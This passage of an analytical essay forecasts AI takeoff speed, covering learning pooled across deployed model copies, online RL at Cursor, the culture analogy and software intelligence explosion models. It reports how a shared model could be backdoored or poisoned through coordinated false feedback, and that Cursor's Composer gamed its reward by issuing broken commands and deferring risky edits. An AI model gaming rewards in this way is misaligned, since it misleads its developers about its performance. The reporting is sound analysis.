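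A shared model can also learn things that somebody planted. Patel asks how developers would stop users from inserting a backdoor, a hidden instruction that changes the model's behaviour when a certain signal appears. More crudely, a coffee supplier could use hundreds of accounts to report that its rival's beans make people ill. Averaging over a million copies would dilute a lie from one account, but it would dilute one manager's true warning about nut allergies just as much. Any method that spreads one copy's discovery to all the others can also spread an attacker's lie, unless something checks each report first, which takes time.

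Constant updates also complicate safety testing. Regulators and developers often plan to test a model once, between training and release. Patel points out that there would be no such gap if the weights changed every day, and suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead. He adds that most alignment methods are designed to make a fixed set of weights behave well, and that he knows of little research on keeping a model trustworthy while it continues to learn.

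Firms could avoid sharing by having their own separately updated weights, but this is expensive for small users. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. If thousands of conversations use the same weights, the chips can read them once for all of those conversations. Patel roughly calculates that chips running DeepSeek V3, a large open model, are underused unless they work on more than 2,400 conversations at once. A large company could keep that many going. He estimates that one person with a private set of weights might pay at least a hundred times as much per token. Small adapters would avoid most of this cost, if they can hold what the model has to learn. Individuals and small firms therefore have a financial reason to use a shared model, while the largest firms, which probably have the most to teach it, can afford to keep their own.

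### What deployed products learn from use

Most of the AI products described in 2025 and 2026 learn from their users slowly or only through notes. Jain (2025) wrote in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most language model providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and gave users a new model only every few months. Cursor, which makes a code editor, is a well-documented exception.

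Cursor Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever *p* is below 25%. Cursor released an updated model, collected users' reactions to it and was ready for the next update within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) shows that the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. From an enormous amount of pooled experience, the model had mainly learned when not to interrupt.

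*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from real use, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result for regressions. A new version can reach users every five hours. About 6,700 copies running at Steinhardt's human speed would produce a billion tokens in that time, so Composer pools the experience of thousands of copies several times a day.

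The gains were modest. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues explain that progress takes large batches because the signal is noisy. They use real users because a user is much harder to simulate than a computer. But whether a user keeps an edit or complains about it gives the model very little information about the user's reasons, and nothing in these results resembles an employee gradually mastering a job.

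Other products keep what they learn out of the shared weights:

- Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* describes a demonstration in which an AI agent counted test orders as sales. A user complained, a second model drafted a diagnosis, and an employee approved the rule that the agent should leave such orders out. When a different user later asked about another period, the agent found the rule and gave the right figure, 5,451 instead of 5,734. The weights never changed.
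- The start-up Trajectory lets companies retrain an openly available model on feedback from their own use of it, according to Inc. Russia. Its clients include Harvey, which uses it to teach models to analyse contracts. Each client improves its own model, so this is learning on the job without pooling between firms.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a research prototype that goes further in one respect, by directly editing some of its own 27 billion weights. The edits raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. This was the best result from a small number of sessions, and nobody had replicated it. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate.

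As of late 2026, each of the three parts of what Patel describes exists in some product. Snowflake's agent passes one user's correction to another, Trajectory's clients retrain models on their own work, and Cursor trains one set of weights on reactions from all its users. None of these products combines all three across different jobs.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that only deployment supplies the problems a generally capable system has to practise on. On this argument, developers can't automate AI research inside their own data centres, let the software improve itself and release a finished superintelligence, though they might prefer to, given how little pooled experience has achieved.

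The name comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An isolated laboratory can improve its models only against its own tests. Reed expects the test scores to rise sharply while the models remain mediocre at most other things.

Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. AI companies mostly lack the material for practice, because the internet contains a great deal of writing about tasks but few records of anyone doing them. Programming is the big exception, since the text of a program is the product itself. Reed's example is the card game Dominion, which has plenty of published strategy advice. A model trained on that advice learns to write convincing advice, but the training doesn't reward winning. He likens this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

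In his view, more efficient learning doesn't solve the problem, because even a learner that needs a thousand times less data can't learn without any. Simulations don't solve it either, because a laboratory can't tell whether its simulated negotiations are realistic unless it already understands real ones. Reed notes that even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic grading accepts on one popular benchmark. For anything sold in a market, some of the information doesn't exist yet, because customers reveal what they want only when they choose. The café manager faced this problem when pricing coffee.

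Reed is right that a closed laboratory couldn't learn everything, but it could learn more than he claims. Practice on one task often helps with another. In the Absolute Zero experiment, a model that practised only on short programs became much better at mathematics. Those fields are closely related, but people also transfer skills between less similar settings. An experienced manager who moves to a new country usually needs weeks to adjust, not another career's worth of experience. A learner that could transfer skills this well would have some relevant data on most jobs.

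He also doubts that a laboratory could develop an excellent method of learning on the job without real jobs to test it on. A laboratory could at least test whether a method copes with unfamiliar problems, by trying it on games, programming languages or scientific records withheld from the model's training. Success on these tests would be evidence, though not proof, that the method would also work for running a company.

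Human entrepreneurs also can't know what customers will choose before they choose it. An AI system could become superhuman at business by learning more from each customer than people do, or by seeing more customers. So the argument about markets shows that AI needs contact with the world, but not how much it needs. Once some data exists, efficient learning becomes valuable again.

Goodhart's law also applies to training on real use. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the developers of its programming assistant Copilot originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, until they realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Composer learned to exploit its reward in two ways. It first learned to issue a broken command on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training program threw out such cases. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking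 the user questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that every exploit works like a bug report, but their engineers still had to notice the exploits and repair the reward.

### What the need for deployment implies for speed

AI research is the one job for which developers can supply all the real problems themselves, so it could accelerate inside a closed company even if Reed is right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success was very uneven, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The rapid rise supports people who expect a software explosion, while the unevenness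 supports Reed, who sees no reason why automating research would make models equally good at everything.

If he is right about other fields, how fast each one advances would depend partly on how long it takes to see results. The next table assumes that a skill takes ten rounds of learning, each building on the last. The five-hour wait is Composer's update cycle, and the other waiting times are illustrations.

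| Work | Wait for results in each round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code | 5 hours | About 2 days |
| Setting prices in a café | 6 months | 5 years |
| Treating a slow disease | 3 years | 30 years |

More copies and more efficient learning could both reduce the number of rounds needed, because more copies can test more ideas in each round and a more efficient learner gets more out of each result. Cutting ten six-month rounds of pricing experiments to three, for example, would reduce the total time from five years to 18 months. But neither can shorten a round. Takeoff could therefore be fast in software and mathematics but take years in medicine or management, even with millions of copies sharing everything they learn.

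Progress from deployment would also be harder to hide. Reed thinks policymakers pay too much attention to AI systems that companies use only internally, because the decisive progress would happen in view of customers. He expects organisations with records of real work to gain bargaining power, and AI companies to take over whole lines of business to get the experience. Patel expects AI companies to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. In his view, a delay like that would mean giving up four months of learning once models learn mainly from deployment.

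## Human culture as a precedent, and sharing between rival developers

People also pool what they learn, and some researchers treat the results as a precedent for a fast takeoff. Human brains are only three or four times as big as chimpanzee brains, and the two species share about 95% of their DNA. Yet only humans have built nuclear power stations and landed on the Moon.

### How culture could cause a jump

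One explanation is that human knowledge began to accumulate. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that individual humans wouldn't be much more intelligent than other apes without the knowledge they get from other people. Each generation starts with much of what the last one knew and adds a little. He also argues that culture favoured bigger brains, because people who could absorb more of this knowledge did better.

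People can pass on only what they can say, write or demonstrate, and their pupils need years to absorb it. AI systems could pass on more of what they learn, and much faster. The argument is that if slow and partial sharing made humans so powerful, fast and nearly complete sharing between AI systems might cause another jump in capability.

A small change in learning could have a large effect on culture. Suppose a skill passes from one person to the next, each learner has a probability *p* of copying it correctly, and the skill dies out at the first failure. On average, 1/(1 − *p*) people will have the skill before it dies out. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites work by Lewis and Laland in which raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles the length of the chain, here from 10 people to 20. At 99%, it is 100 people. Culture might therefore suddenly become much more useful to a species whose memory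 improves slightly.

But the formula also suggests the next jump would be smaller. Longer chains help because they give someone time to improve the skill before it disappears. Writing already preserves most important knowledge for centuries, so perfect copying wouldn't save much more. AI systems would gain mainly by avoiding the years each person spends learning, and training on human writing has already given them much of that gain.

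The human jump was also slow by the standards of culture. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) points out that it came long after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, and that it has been speeding up ever since. Early humans could presumably have learned modern mathematics, but nobody could teach it to them. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and began farming about 12,000 years ago, after 96% of its history had passed. The jump was sudden compared with the evolution of a new organ, but it took more than ten thousand generations of people learning from each other.

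### Better brains or different aims

Yudkowsky gives more of the credit to brains. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his view that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence, like a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone fits the last gear. He has also argued that a small change in design can improve performance in many fields at once. His reasoning is that evolution can't have added many genes in the time available, yet brains that were good at chipping stone axes and outwitting other people were also good enough for nuclear physics. If he is right, the precedent is mainly a reason to expect sudden gains from better algorithms, with or without better sharing.

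The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, thinks we can learn little about AI from the human precedent, because evolution wasn't selecting for anything like scientific ability. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on inventing tools or accumulating culture, so evolution may have missed simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at both. Evolution acts mostly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing knowledge to the next generation even when their group benefits enormously. Once evolution starts to favour an ability, it can improve very quickly. Developers, by contrast, are always trying to make AI useful, so Christiano expects its usefulness to improve more smoothly.

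*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides this argument into two claims. It assigns a 50% probability to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. It assigns 30% to the second, that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement to AI. AI researchers have missed big opportunities before, for example when they dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*. A late discovery may also have a bigger effect than an early one, because developers can apply it with more compute.

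Developers already know about shared learning. Bostrom described it in 2014, and they already average updates across thousands of chips. But they still lack a good way for a model to keep learning from its work after release. We can't tell from the human precedent whether such a method would cause a sudden jump. It could have a large effect within weeks if it arrives when millions of copies are already at work, but there may never be a single jump if the methods improve a little each year, as Greenblatt expects.

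### What disappears at the end of a life or a session

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope offers a more specific explanation of the human jump. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields.) An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but what it learned is lost when the animal dies. On his account, only the genes reach the next generation, and they change very slowly.

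Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, compared with one for evolution. If culture passes on only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Brains had been learning quickly all along, so the jump didn't require a sudden improvement in them once humans found a way to keep some of what they learned.

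He argues that AI development has no comparable waste to remove. Developers put their compute into one big training run because this gets better results than dividing it among millions of tiny models and then deleting them. They usually start each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses several times as much compute as the last. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much compute as the newest one, so reusing all that work wouldn't make a dramatic difference.

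But *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, points out that today's models still lose what they learn in use. This loss at the end of each session is a little like the loss of what an animal has learned when it dies.

The loss from this is real and worth fixing, but a rough calculation suggests that it is probably far smaller than the one humans escaped. At 500 tokens a minute, Steinhardt's figure for human speed, a million copies would produce about 260 trillion tokens a year. A large model might train on 15 trillion, so even if developers could save and use everything, each year of work would supply less than 20 times as much text as the original training, and much of it would be repetitive. Models might learn more per word from records of real work than from web pages, but they would have to learn thousands of times more per word to match the factor of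 100,000 in Pope's estimate.

The reply's main objection is that many animals already pass on some of what they learn. Parents teach their young, and young beavers benefit from dams that earlier beavers built. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it, which could support a great deal of imitation. If monkeys had this much capacity to learn from each other and gained so little from it, a lack of capacity may not have held them back.

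Perhaps animals lacked a particular piece of culture. In the reply's thought experiment, repeating a certain 128-bit spell gives an animal a 50% advantage over its rivals. Plenty of animals could pass on 128 bits, so the jump would come when one of them discovered the spell by chance. AI systems could make a similar jump without any improvement in how they share. A commenter answers that without language, animals couldn't pass on general knowledge about the world. This seems right, because a young monkey can copy how its mother opens a nut but can't learn from her about a drought that happened before it was born.

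Pope concludes that if we understand the cause of the human jump and it doesn't apply to AI, evolution shouldn't influence AI forecasts at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons. Pope's conclusion is too strong while the cause remains disputed, but his calculation identifies how much learning currently goes to waste as something to check in any version of the culture argument.

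### AI systems that look for their own lessons

Pope still thinks AI systems could cause a fast takeoff in two other ways, by doing AI research or by seeking out training data that would give them useful new abilities. To improve at bioengineering, for example, a system could run experiments, learn from the results and choose the next experiments, in a cycle much faster than human science.

This would combine a curriculum with new experience, since the system would choose what to study and get its answers from the world. Pope expects a less abrupt change than human culture caused, because it wouldn't suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the old one. He also expects narrower gains. Humans became good at so many things by broadening what they studied over many generations, while a system with better data on cells would mostly get better at biology. The cells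 would also still grow at their usual speed.

AI systems could each learn a different field and teach the others. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) lists cultural learning as one of three ways AI could go from human-level to superhuman, alongside copying and recursive improvement. According to the summary *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, AI systems might develop their own culture that makes them much better at coordinating. Ngo guesses that data, compute and algorithms give AI a bigger advantage than these three, and says he wrote about the three because they had received less attention.

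Programming agents that improve each other's skill files already have a crude form of culture. But they have to tell good notes from bad ones, or errors will accumulate along with useful knowledge. Lukas Gloor suggests that this judgement, as part of a wider ability to learn how to learn, could produce a jump in capabilities.

Gloor imagines uploading his 12-year-old self, making many copies, and giving them 1,000 years of subjective time to read the internet and produce useful research. They would probably fail. So would copies of his 19-year-old self, but those might also do extremely well, because they would be better at planning, dividing the work and noticing when an approach wasn't working. Gloor thinks the change between those ages might be sudden. If so, an AI system just above the threshold could learn far more from the same internet than one just below it.

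Gloor calls parts of this highly speculative and raises a good objection, that books about how to learn and think better rarely transform their readers. He replies that most readers have already picked up the best advice from the people around them, and that someone who had grown up without any of it might improve enormously. But this reply doesn't help much with language models, which were trained on those books. They may be unable to apply the advice, in which case that ability could still come suddenly, but the thought experiment doesn't show that it would.

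### Hanson and Yudkowsky on trading knowledge

Shared learning could speed up one developer or all of them, depending on what passes between rivals. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could improve quickly enough to leave everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their arguments.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve those same tools and keeps the improvements secret until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team built computer tools partly to help themselves build better ones, and they were years ahead of almost everybody. But they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson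 thinks this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He also listed factors that make the best competitor's lead larger or smaller. Four of them apply directly to shared learning:

| Factor | Effect on the lead | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Past success helps a competitor succeed again | Larger | A better model attracts more users and learns from them |
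| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Larger | One developer finds a much better way to learn from use |
| Information leaks | Smaller | Researchers change jobs, and rivals study the model's answers |
| Competitors share standards | Smaller | Most language models use similar designs and similar text |

Hanson thought leaks had become more important over time. The ancestors of all present life seem to have eliminated every other form, whereas farming and industry spread with much less inequality between competitors. Yudkowsky accepted the factors on the list but put most weight on how success builds on itself. He added that competitors with very different designs would vary more in performance, which might weaken the effect of shared standards.

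They also disagreed about the role of knowledge in AI. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand for computers to use, because he thought AI systems learned slowly mainly for lack of knowledge. He granted that different systems had great trouble communicating, but saw this as a reason to expect that systems able to share would win. Yudkowsky expected systems with different designs to store their knowledge so differently that trading it would be extremely hard.

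*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate, concluded that Hanson's predictions had probably done a little better overall. It judged that trading knowledge had turned out to be fairly easy. Developers had adapted language models to handle images, reused what one network had learned in other tasks, and averaged the weights of related image generators. Several commenters disagreed. One was surprised by how rarely developers reused anything from old models when training new ones. Another pointed out that averaging weights requires a shared starting point, which most large models don't have.

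Yudkowsky was right that one model's weights are usually no use to a model with a different design. But models can still teach each other through text, a common format that both he and Hanson underrated. So learning spreads between developers, as Hanson expected, but it spreads much more easily among copies of one model.

One commenter thought there was little trade between language models because most had trained on nearly the same text and had little to offer each other. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel says there are currently fewer than five prominent AI "minds", all quite similar, but he expects learning from different experiences to make them more diverse. Developers would then have more to gain from each other's models and more reason to protect their own.

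### How big a lead experience could give

Patel's *8 Predictions* includes a version of Hanson's first factor. Once models learn from deployment, the best one gets the most use and the hardest work, so it improves further. He expects the rewards for being ahead to grow.

Patel finds it plausible that learning from many copies follows a power law, which can be used to estimate how large this effect might be. Suppose the leader's model has ten times as much experience as its closest rival's and both learn equally well from it. If errors fall as experience to the power −0.1, the leader's model makes about 21% fewer errors. With an exponent of −0.3, it makes about half as many. Either difference could attract customers, but the ratio of the two error rates stays the same as long as both models' experience grows at the same percentage rate. For the leader to keep widening the gap, its share of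 the work has to keep rising.

Patel also expects customers to find it harder to switch AI companies. A programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. If a model had spent months learning how a company works, replacing it would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one. Cloud computing firms make high profits even though their services are similar, which he attributes to the time and money customers need to switch. AI companies could make high profits for the same reason.

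This second advantage protects profits more than it speeds up learning. If the café chain's AI manager knows that the Leeds branch floods every winter, the chain has a reason to keep that manager, but the knowledge doesn't improve the model for anyone else. The chain could also ask the old manager to write handover notes for a new one. How well that worked would depend on how much of the job can be written down, which is also the issue with Patel's saxophone players.

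### What rivals can copy

A rival can also learn from the leader by becoming a customer. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each accused Chinese developers of training on its models' outputs without permission. Both companies have commercial reasons to complain, but the method is plausible because distillation doesn't require access to the teacher model's weights.

Rivals can't distil as efficiently as the model's owner, though. They normally see the model's answers but not its probabilities. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, training on answers alone passed on less of the teachers' skill than on-policy distillation did. Those students also started from the same model as their teachers, which a rival's student wouldn't. The owner can also make copying harder by closing suspicious accounts or hiding the model's reasoning.

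But a developer can't hide its model's answers from its customers. If it releases its best model early to learn from real work, rivals can also start copying the model early. They could copy general skills, such as how to negotiate with a supplier, by asking the model to do many negotiations. They would find it much harder to copy what the model had learned about one customer, if the developer kept that knowledge separate from the shared weights. Developers could therefore keep existing customers while their lead in general ability shrank.

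Epoch AI has estimated that the best open models, whose weights anybody can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. This gap gives some idea of how long such leads last, and a lead that short fits Hanson's view better than the story of UberTool.

However, it doesn't show how much of the catching up comes from copying, because developers also read the same research, hire from each other and make the same discoveries independently. The estimate also describes models that learned little from deployment, so it can't refute Patel's prediction about models that learn a lot from deployment.

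A four-month lead would also be a larger advantage during a takeoff. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimate, a developer four months ahead has software about 1.6 times as efficient as its followers'. If progress became ten times faster and followers still took four months to catch up, the leader's software would be about 100 times as efficient. Followers would have to catch up in about 12 days to keep the gap at 1.6 times.

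Followers could manage that only if copying became faster along with everything else. AI researchers might help them find out what the leader had done, and distilling a new skill into an existing model already takes much less compute than discovering it. But if the leader had changed the model's design and pretrained it again, followers might need a new training run, which currently takes about three months. Shared learning could then speed up every developer and still leave the leader further ahead.

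## What the gains would do to takeoff forecasts

Whether progress could become ten times faster depends partly on where the gains from better curricula and sharing enter AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate a software intelligence explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and their model allows a rough answer. Its estimate of how far software can improve includes guesses about better training data and better coordination between copies.

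### How the model works

The simulation starts when a company's AI can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, better software provides more research labour, which improves the software further:

growth of software = *a* × (research input)^λ × *S*^(1−β)

research input = (labour)^α × (compute for experiments)^(1−α)

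*S* is the level of software. It doubles with any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies. Labour grows in proportion to *S*, the compute for experiments never changes, and *a* sets the starting speed. The other three letters have these meanings and median values:

- λ (0.6) is below 1 because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.
- β (0.25) measures how much harder improvements are to find as software gets better.
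- α (0.5) is the weight of labour in research, as opposed to experiments.

Combining the two lines gives the time each doubling of software takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

where *p* = λα and *r* = λα/β. At the medians, *p* is 0.3 and *r* is 1.2, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. If *r* were 2.4 it would take 11% less, and if *r* were 0.6 it would take 15% more.

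Davidson and Houlden reached 1.2 by adjusting Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it because more efficient training also makes models more capable, and raised it again for improvements made after the main training run. They lowered it to 1.7 because a fixed stock of chips limits both the number and the size of experiments, and then to 1.2 to account for the progress that software will make before the explosion starts. Several of these steps are guesses, so they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

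Software can't improve forever, and the model puts the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of training efficiency away. *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. Each order of magnitude is worth about one year of AI progress at recent rates. The last input is the speed-up on the first day, which ranges from 2 to 32 times with a median of 8. Running the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges gave the following chances.

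| Progress at recent rates | Achieved within one year | Achieved within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years of progress is the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from more chips, so software alone must make six years' worth of progress to deliver three years of overall progress. An eightfold speed-up does that within a year, even without further acceleration. The 60% figure therefore depends mainly on the initial speed-up, while ten years of progress in one year usually also requires further acceleration.

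### Where better data and sharing enter

Davidson and Houlden guess that the first fully automated researchers will need 100 to a million times as much training compute as a human brain uses in learning over a lifetime. Matching the brain's learning efficiency would provide the first 2 to 6 orders of magnitude of improvement. To estimate how much further software could improve, they list ways to improve on human learning.

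| Improvement on human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more experience than fits in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Higher-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
| A larger share of relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
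| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times |

The guess about quality is based on how much faster people learn from an outstanding teacher, and on the possibility of demonstrations better than any human could give. The guess about relevance is based on how much time people spend on other things, since even an expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on it, and spent years on history and poetry. Coordination covers what copies could communicate without language. A model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it works, and one copy could pass these directly to another.

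Quality, relevance and coordination together account for about 1.5 to 4.5 of the 4 to 14 orders of magnitude in the table. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end of the total from 14 to 10, partly because some gains may appear under more than one heading. The coin problem is an example of this overlap, because its curriculum saves effort only for learners with a weak algorithm.

The guesses about data are also large compared with measured gains. In the small-model experiments, six years of improvements in text data provided a gain of only about one order of magnitude, which developers have already used.

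Sharing could contribute to the first row too. The brain has about 100 trillion connections but takes in about a billion data points in 30 years, which is far too few by the rule developers use for language models. By that rule, a much smaller brain with much more experience could do as well with about 30,000 times less compute. No person lives long enough to get that much experience, but many AI copies could collect it between them. However, the rule might not apply to brains, and someone would still have to find that much worthwhile experience.

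### A longer road or better returns

In the model, all these gains extend the distance to the limit. They make the road longer without making anyone travel faster at the start. If the limit is *D* orders of magnitude away, then after *x* of them

current *r* = starting *r* × (1 − *x*/*D*)

Progress accelerates until *r* falls to 1. This happens after a share of the distance equal to 1 − 1/*r*₀, where *r*₀ is the starting value of *r*. If *r* starts at 1.2, the share is one-sixth.

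At the midpoint of the untrimmed range, better data and coordination together account for 3 of the 9 orders of magnitude, or a little over 2 after trimming. Removing both would move the limit from 11 orders of magnitude away to about 9.

| Starting *r* | Acceleration lasts, limit 11 away | Acceleration lasts, limit 9 away |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 orders of magnitude | 1.5 |
| 2.4 | 6.4 orders of magnitude | 5.3 |

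At the median *r*, raising the limit on what software can achieve a hundredfold only doubles the efficiency at which progress stops accelerating, while doubling *r* raises that efficiency by a factor of nearly 40,000.

A more distant limit also makes takeoff much faster only if returns (*r*) are already high. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so a year of overall progress, which equals two years of software progress, is eight doublings. At that rate, runs with *r* at 1.2 peak at about 1.3 times their starting pace wherever the limit is. Runs with *r* at 2.4 peak at over 25 times their starting pace with the near limit and over 50 times with the far one.

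Software's distance from its limits also affects the estimate of *r*. In their last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden reduced *r* from 1.7 to 1.2, assuming that software was about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and would cover three of them before the explosion. If the distance is eight orders of magnitude instead, the same method gives about 1.1, and acceleration would end after roughly half an order of magnitude. Near the median, the forecast of acceleration is therefore very sensitive to the assumed distance, although the eightfold speed-up at the start would remain.

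A gain compounds if it makes every later doubling easier to achieve. Sharing could do this by raising λ. Human researchers duplicate each other's work and wait months to read each other's results, which is partly why λ is below 1. If AI copies shared what they learned and λ rose from 0.6 to 0.8, *r* would rise from 1.2 to 1.6, and progress would accelerate over 4.1 orders of magnitude instead of 1.8. The starting speed would also rise. In one of Davidson and Houlden's calculations, 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast would make progress 15 times faster, and the higher λ would make it 21 times faster.

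Developers would make this change once, but its effect would compound because λ applies to every round of research. In general, progress can accelerate in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work than the last, provided that shared methods and results save enough repeated work to make up for it (*From Grind to Grasp*, 2026).

Nobody has measured λ for AI researchers who share in this way, and 0.8 is only an illustration. Sharing also wouldn't remove the delay when one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next.

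### New models and inherited knowledge

The basic model leaves out the time it takes to train new models. As progress accelerates, developers have to train new models more often, so each training run has to be shorter. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant in which, each time the pace of progress doubles, one doubling of software efficiency goes toward halving the length of training. If software efficiency has to double five times to double the pace in the basic model, it has to double six times in the variant. After 30 doublings of efficiency, progress would then be 32 times as fast as at the start instead of 64.

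Accounting for retraining hardly changed the results. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without, and the chance of at least ten years was 19% with it and 17% without. Retraining slows the acceleration, but it also slows the later deceleration, because developers can let training runs get longer again.

On these figures, carrying knowledge from one model into its successor wouldn't matter much, since it could only recover the sixth doubling. But the variant assumes that efficiency gains can shorten training without limit. If progress became 50 times faster, a run that now takes three months would have to finish in under two days. The research on batch sizes suggests this would be difficult, because long runs need hundreds of thousands of sequential steps. If training can't be shortened that much, a successor that starts with its predecessor's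 knowledge could keep takeoff going when one that starts from random weights couldn't, though it would probably have to keep the old architecture.

In Davidson and Houlden's other variant, AI gradually speeds up research over five years before full automation. Because this variant begins earlier, they gave it a higher median *r* (1.7) and a more distant limit (14 orders of magnitude). The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. However, any gains developers get from better curricula before full automation leave fewer gains to be made during the explosion itself.

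### The human-quality ceiling

Forecasts based on past software progress may be too optimistic if much of that progress came from better data. In its report on data bottlenecks, Forethought defines a human-quality ceiling as roughly the best data developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have made.

Below the ceiling, improving data mostly means finding or extracting what already exists. For example, a filter can discard bad web pages. For material closer to the ceiling, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Above the ceiling, nothing is left to extract, so AI systems have to make demonstrations better than any they have seen, for instance by thinking about each one for much longer.

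Forethought expects this to be slower but still possible, because hard tasks are easier to set and check than to solve. Human experts already write training tasks they couldn't do themselves. Forethought also points out that data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the ceiling may not matter much.

Some guesses put data generation at around 20% of AI companies' compute, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. If making data took three times as much compute and nothing else changed, work that used 100 units of compute would use 140. If it took ten times as much, the same work would use 280. Forethought would be surprised if data bottlenecks made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. By this rough calculation, the explosion would take less than twice as long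 if the compute needed to make data rose less than sixfold.

### The paradigm tax

Another problem would arise as soon as AI researchers made important discoveries, because language models would have little text from which to learn them. Models know the transformer well because their training text contains an enormous number of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. They need all that material, since they train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

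If AI researchers invent a replacement for the transformer, none of this material will exist for it. Adding a few papers about the new design to the next model's training text won't be enough. A model that matched human researchers at working with transformers might therefore fall behind them at working with its own invention. Forethought calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax.

Developers could offset the tax by having AI write a large and varied curriculum about the new technique. The compute used for the curriculum would then be needed just to keep up, so it would not make progress any faster. Alternatively, developers could find a learning algorithm that needs fewer examples, which would remove the tax.

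Shared learning between copies would also help. In a footnote, Forethought predicts that AI will eventually master new paradigms faster than people do, because thousands of copies can practise a new technique in parallel and gain more experience with it than any person has had time to. A reader of the report raised the opposite possibility, that a meaningful explosion can't begin until AI learns about as efficiently as people, because good research judgement has to keep up with a moving frontier, where there is never much data.

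### Equal handicaps

Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose the step from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months, and the step from there to superintelligence one month. If a shortage of human data makes every step 50% longer, they take six months and a month and a half. The second step still takes a quarter as long as the first, because the shortage lengthens both by the same proportion.

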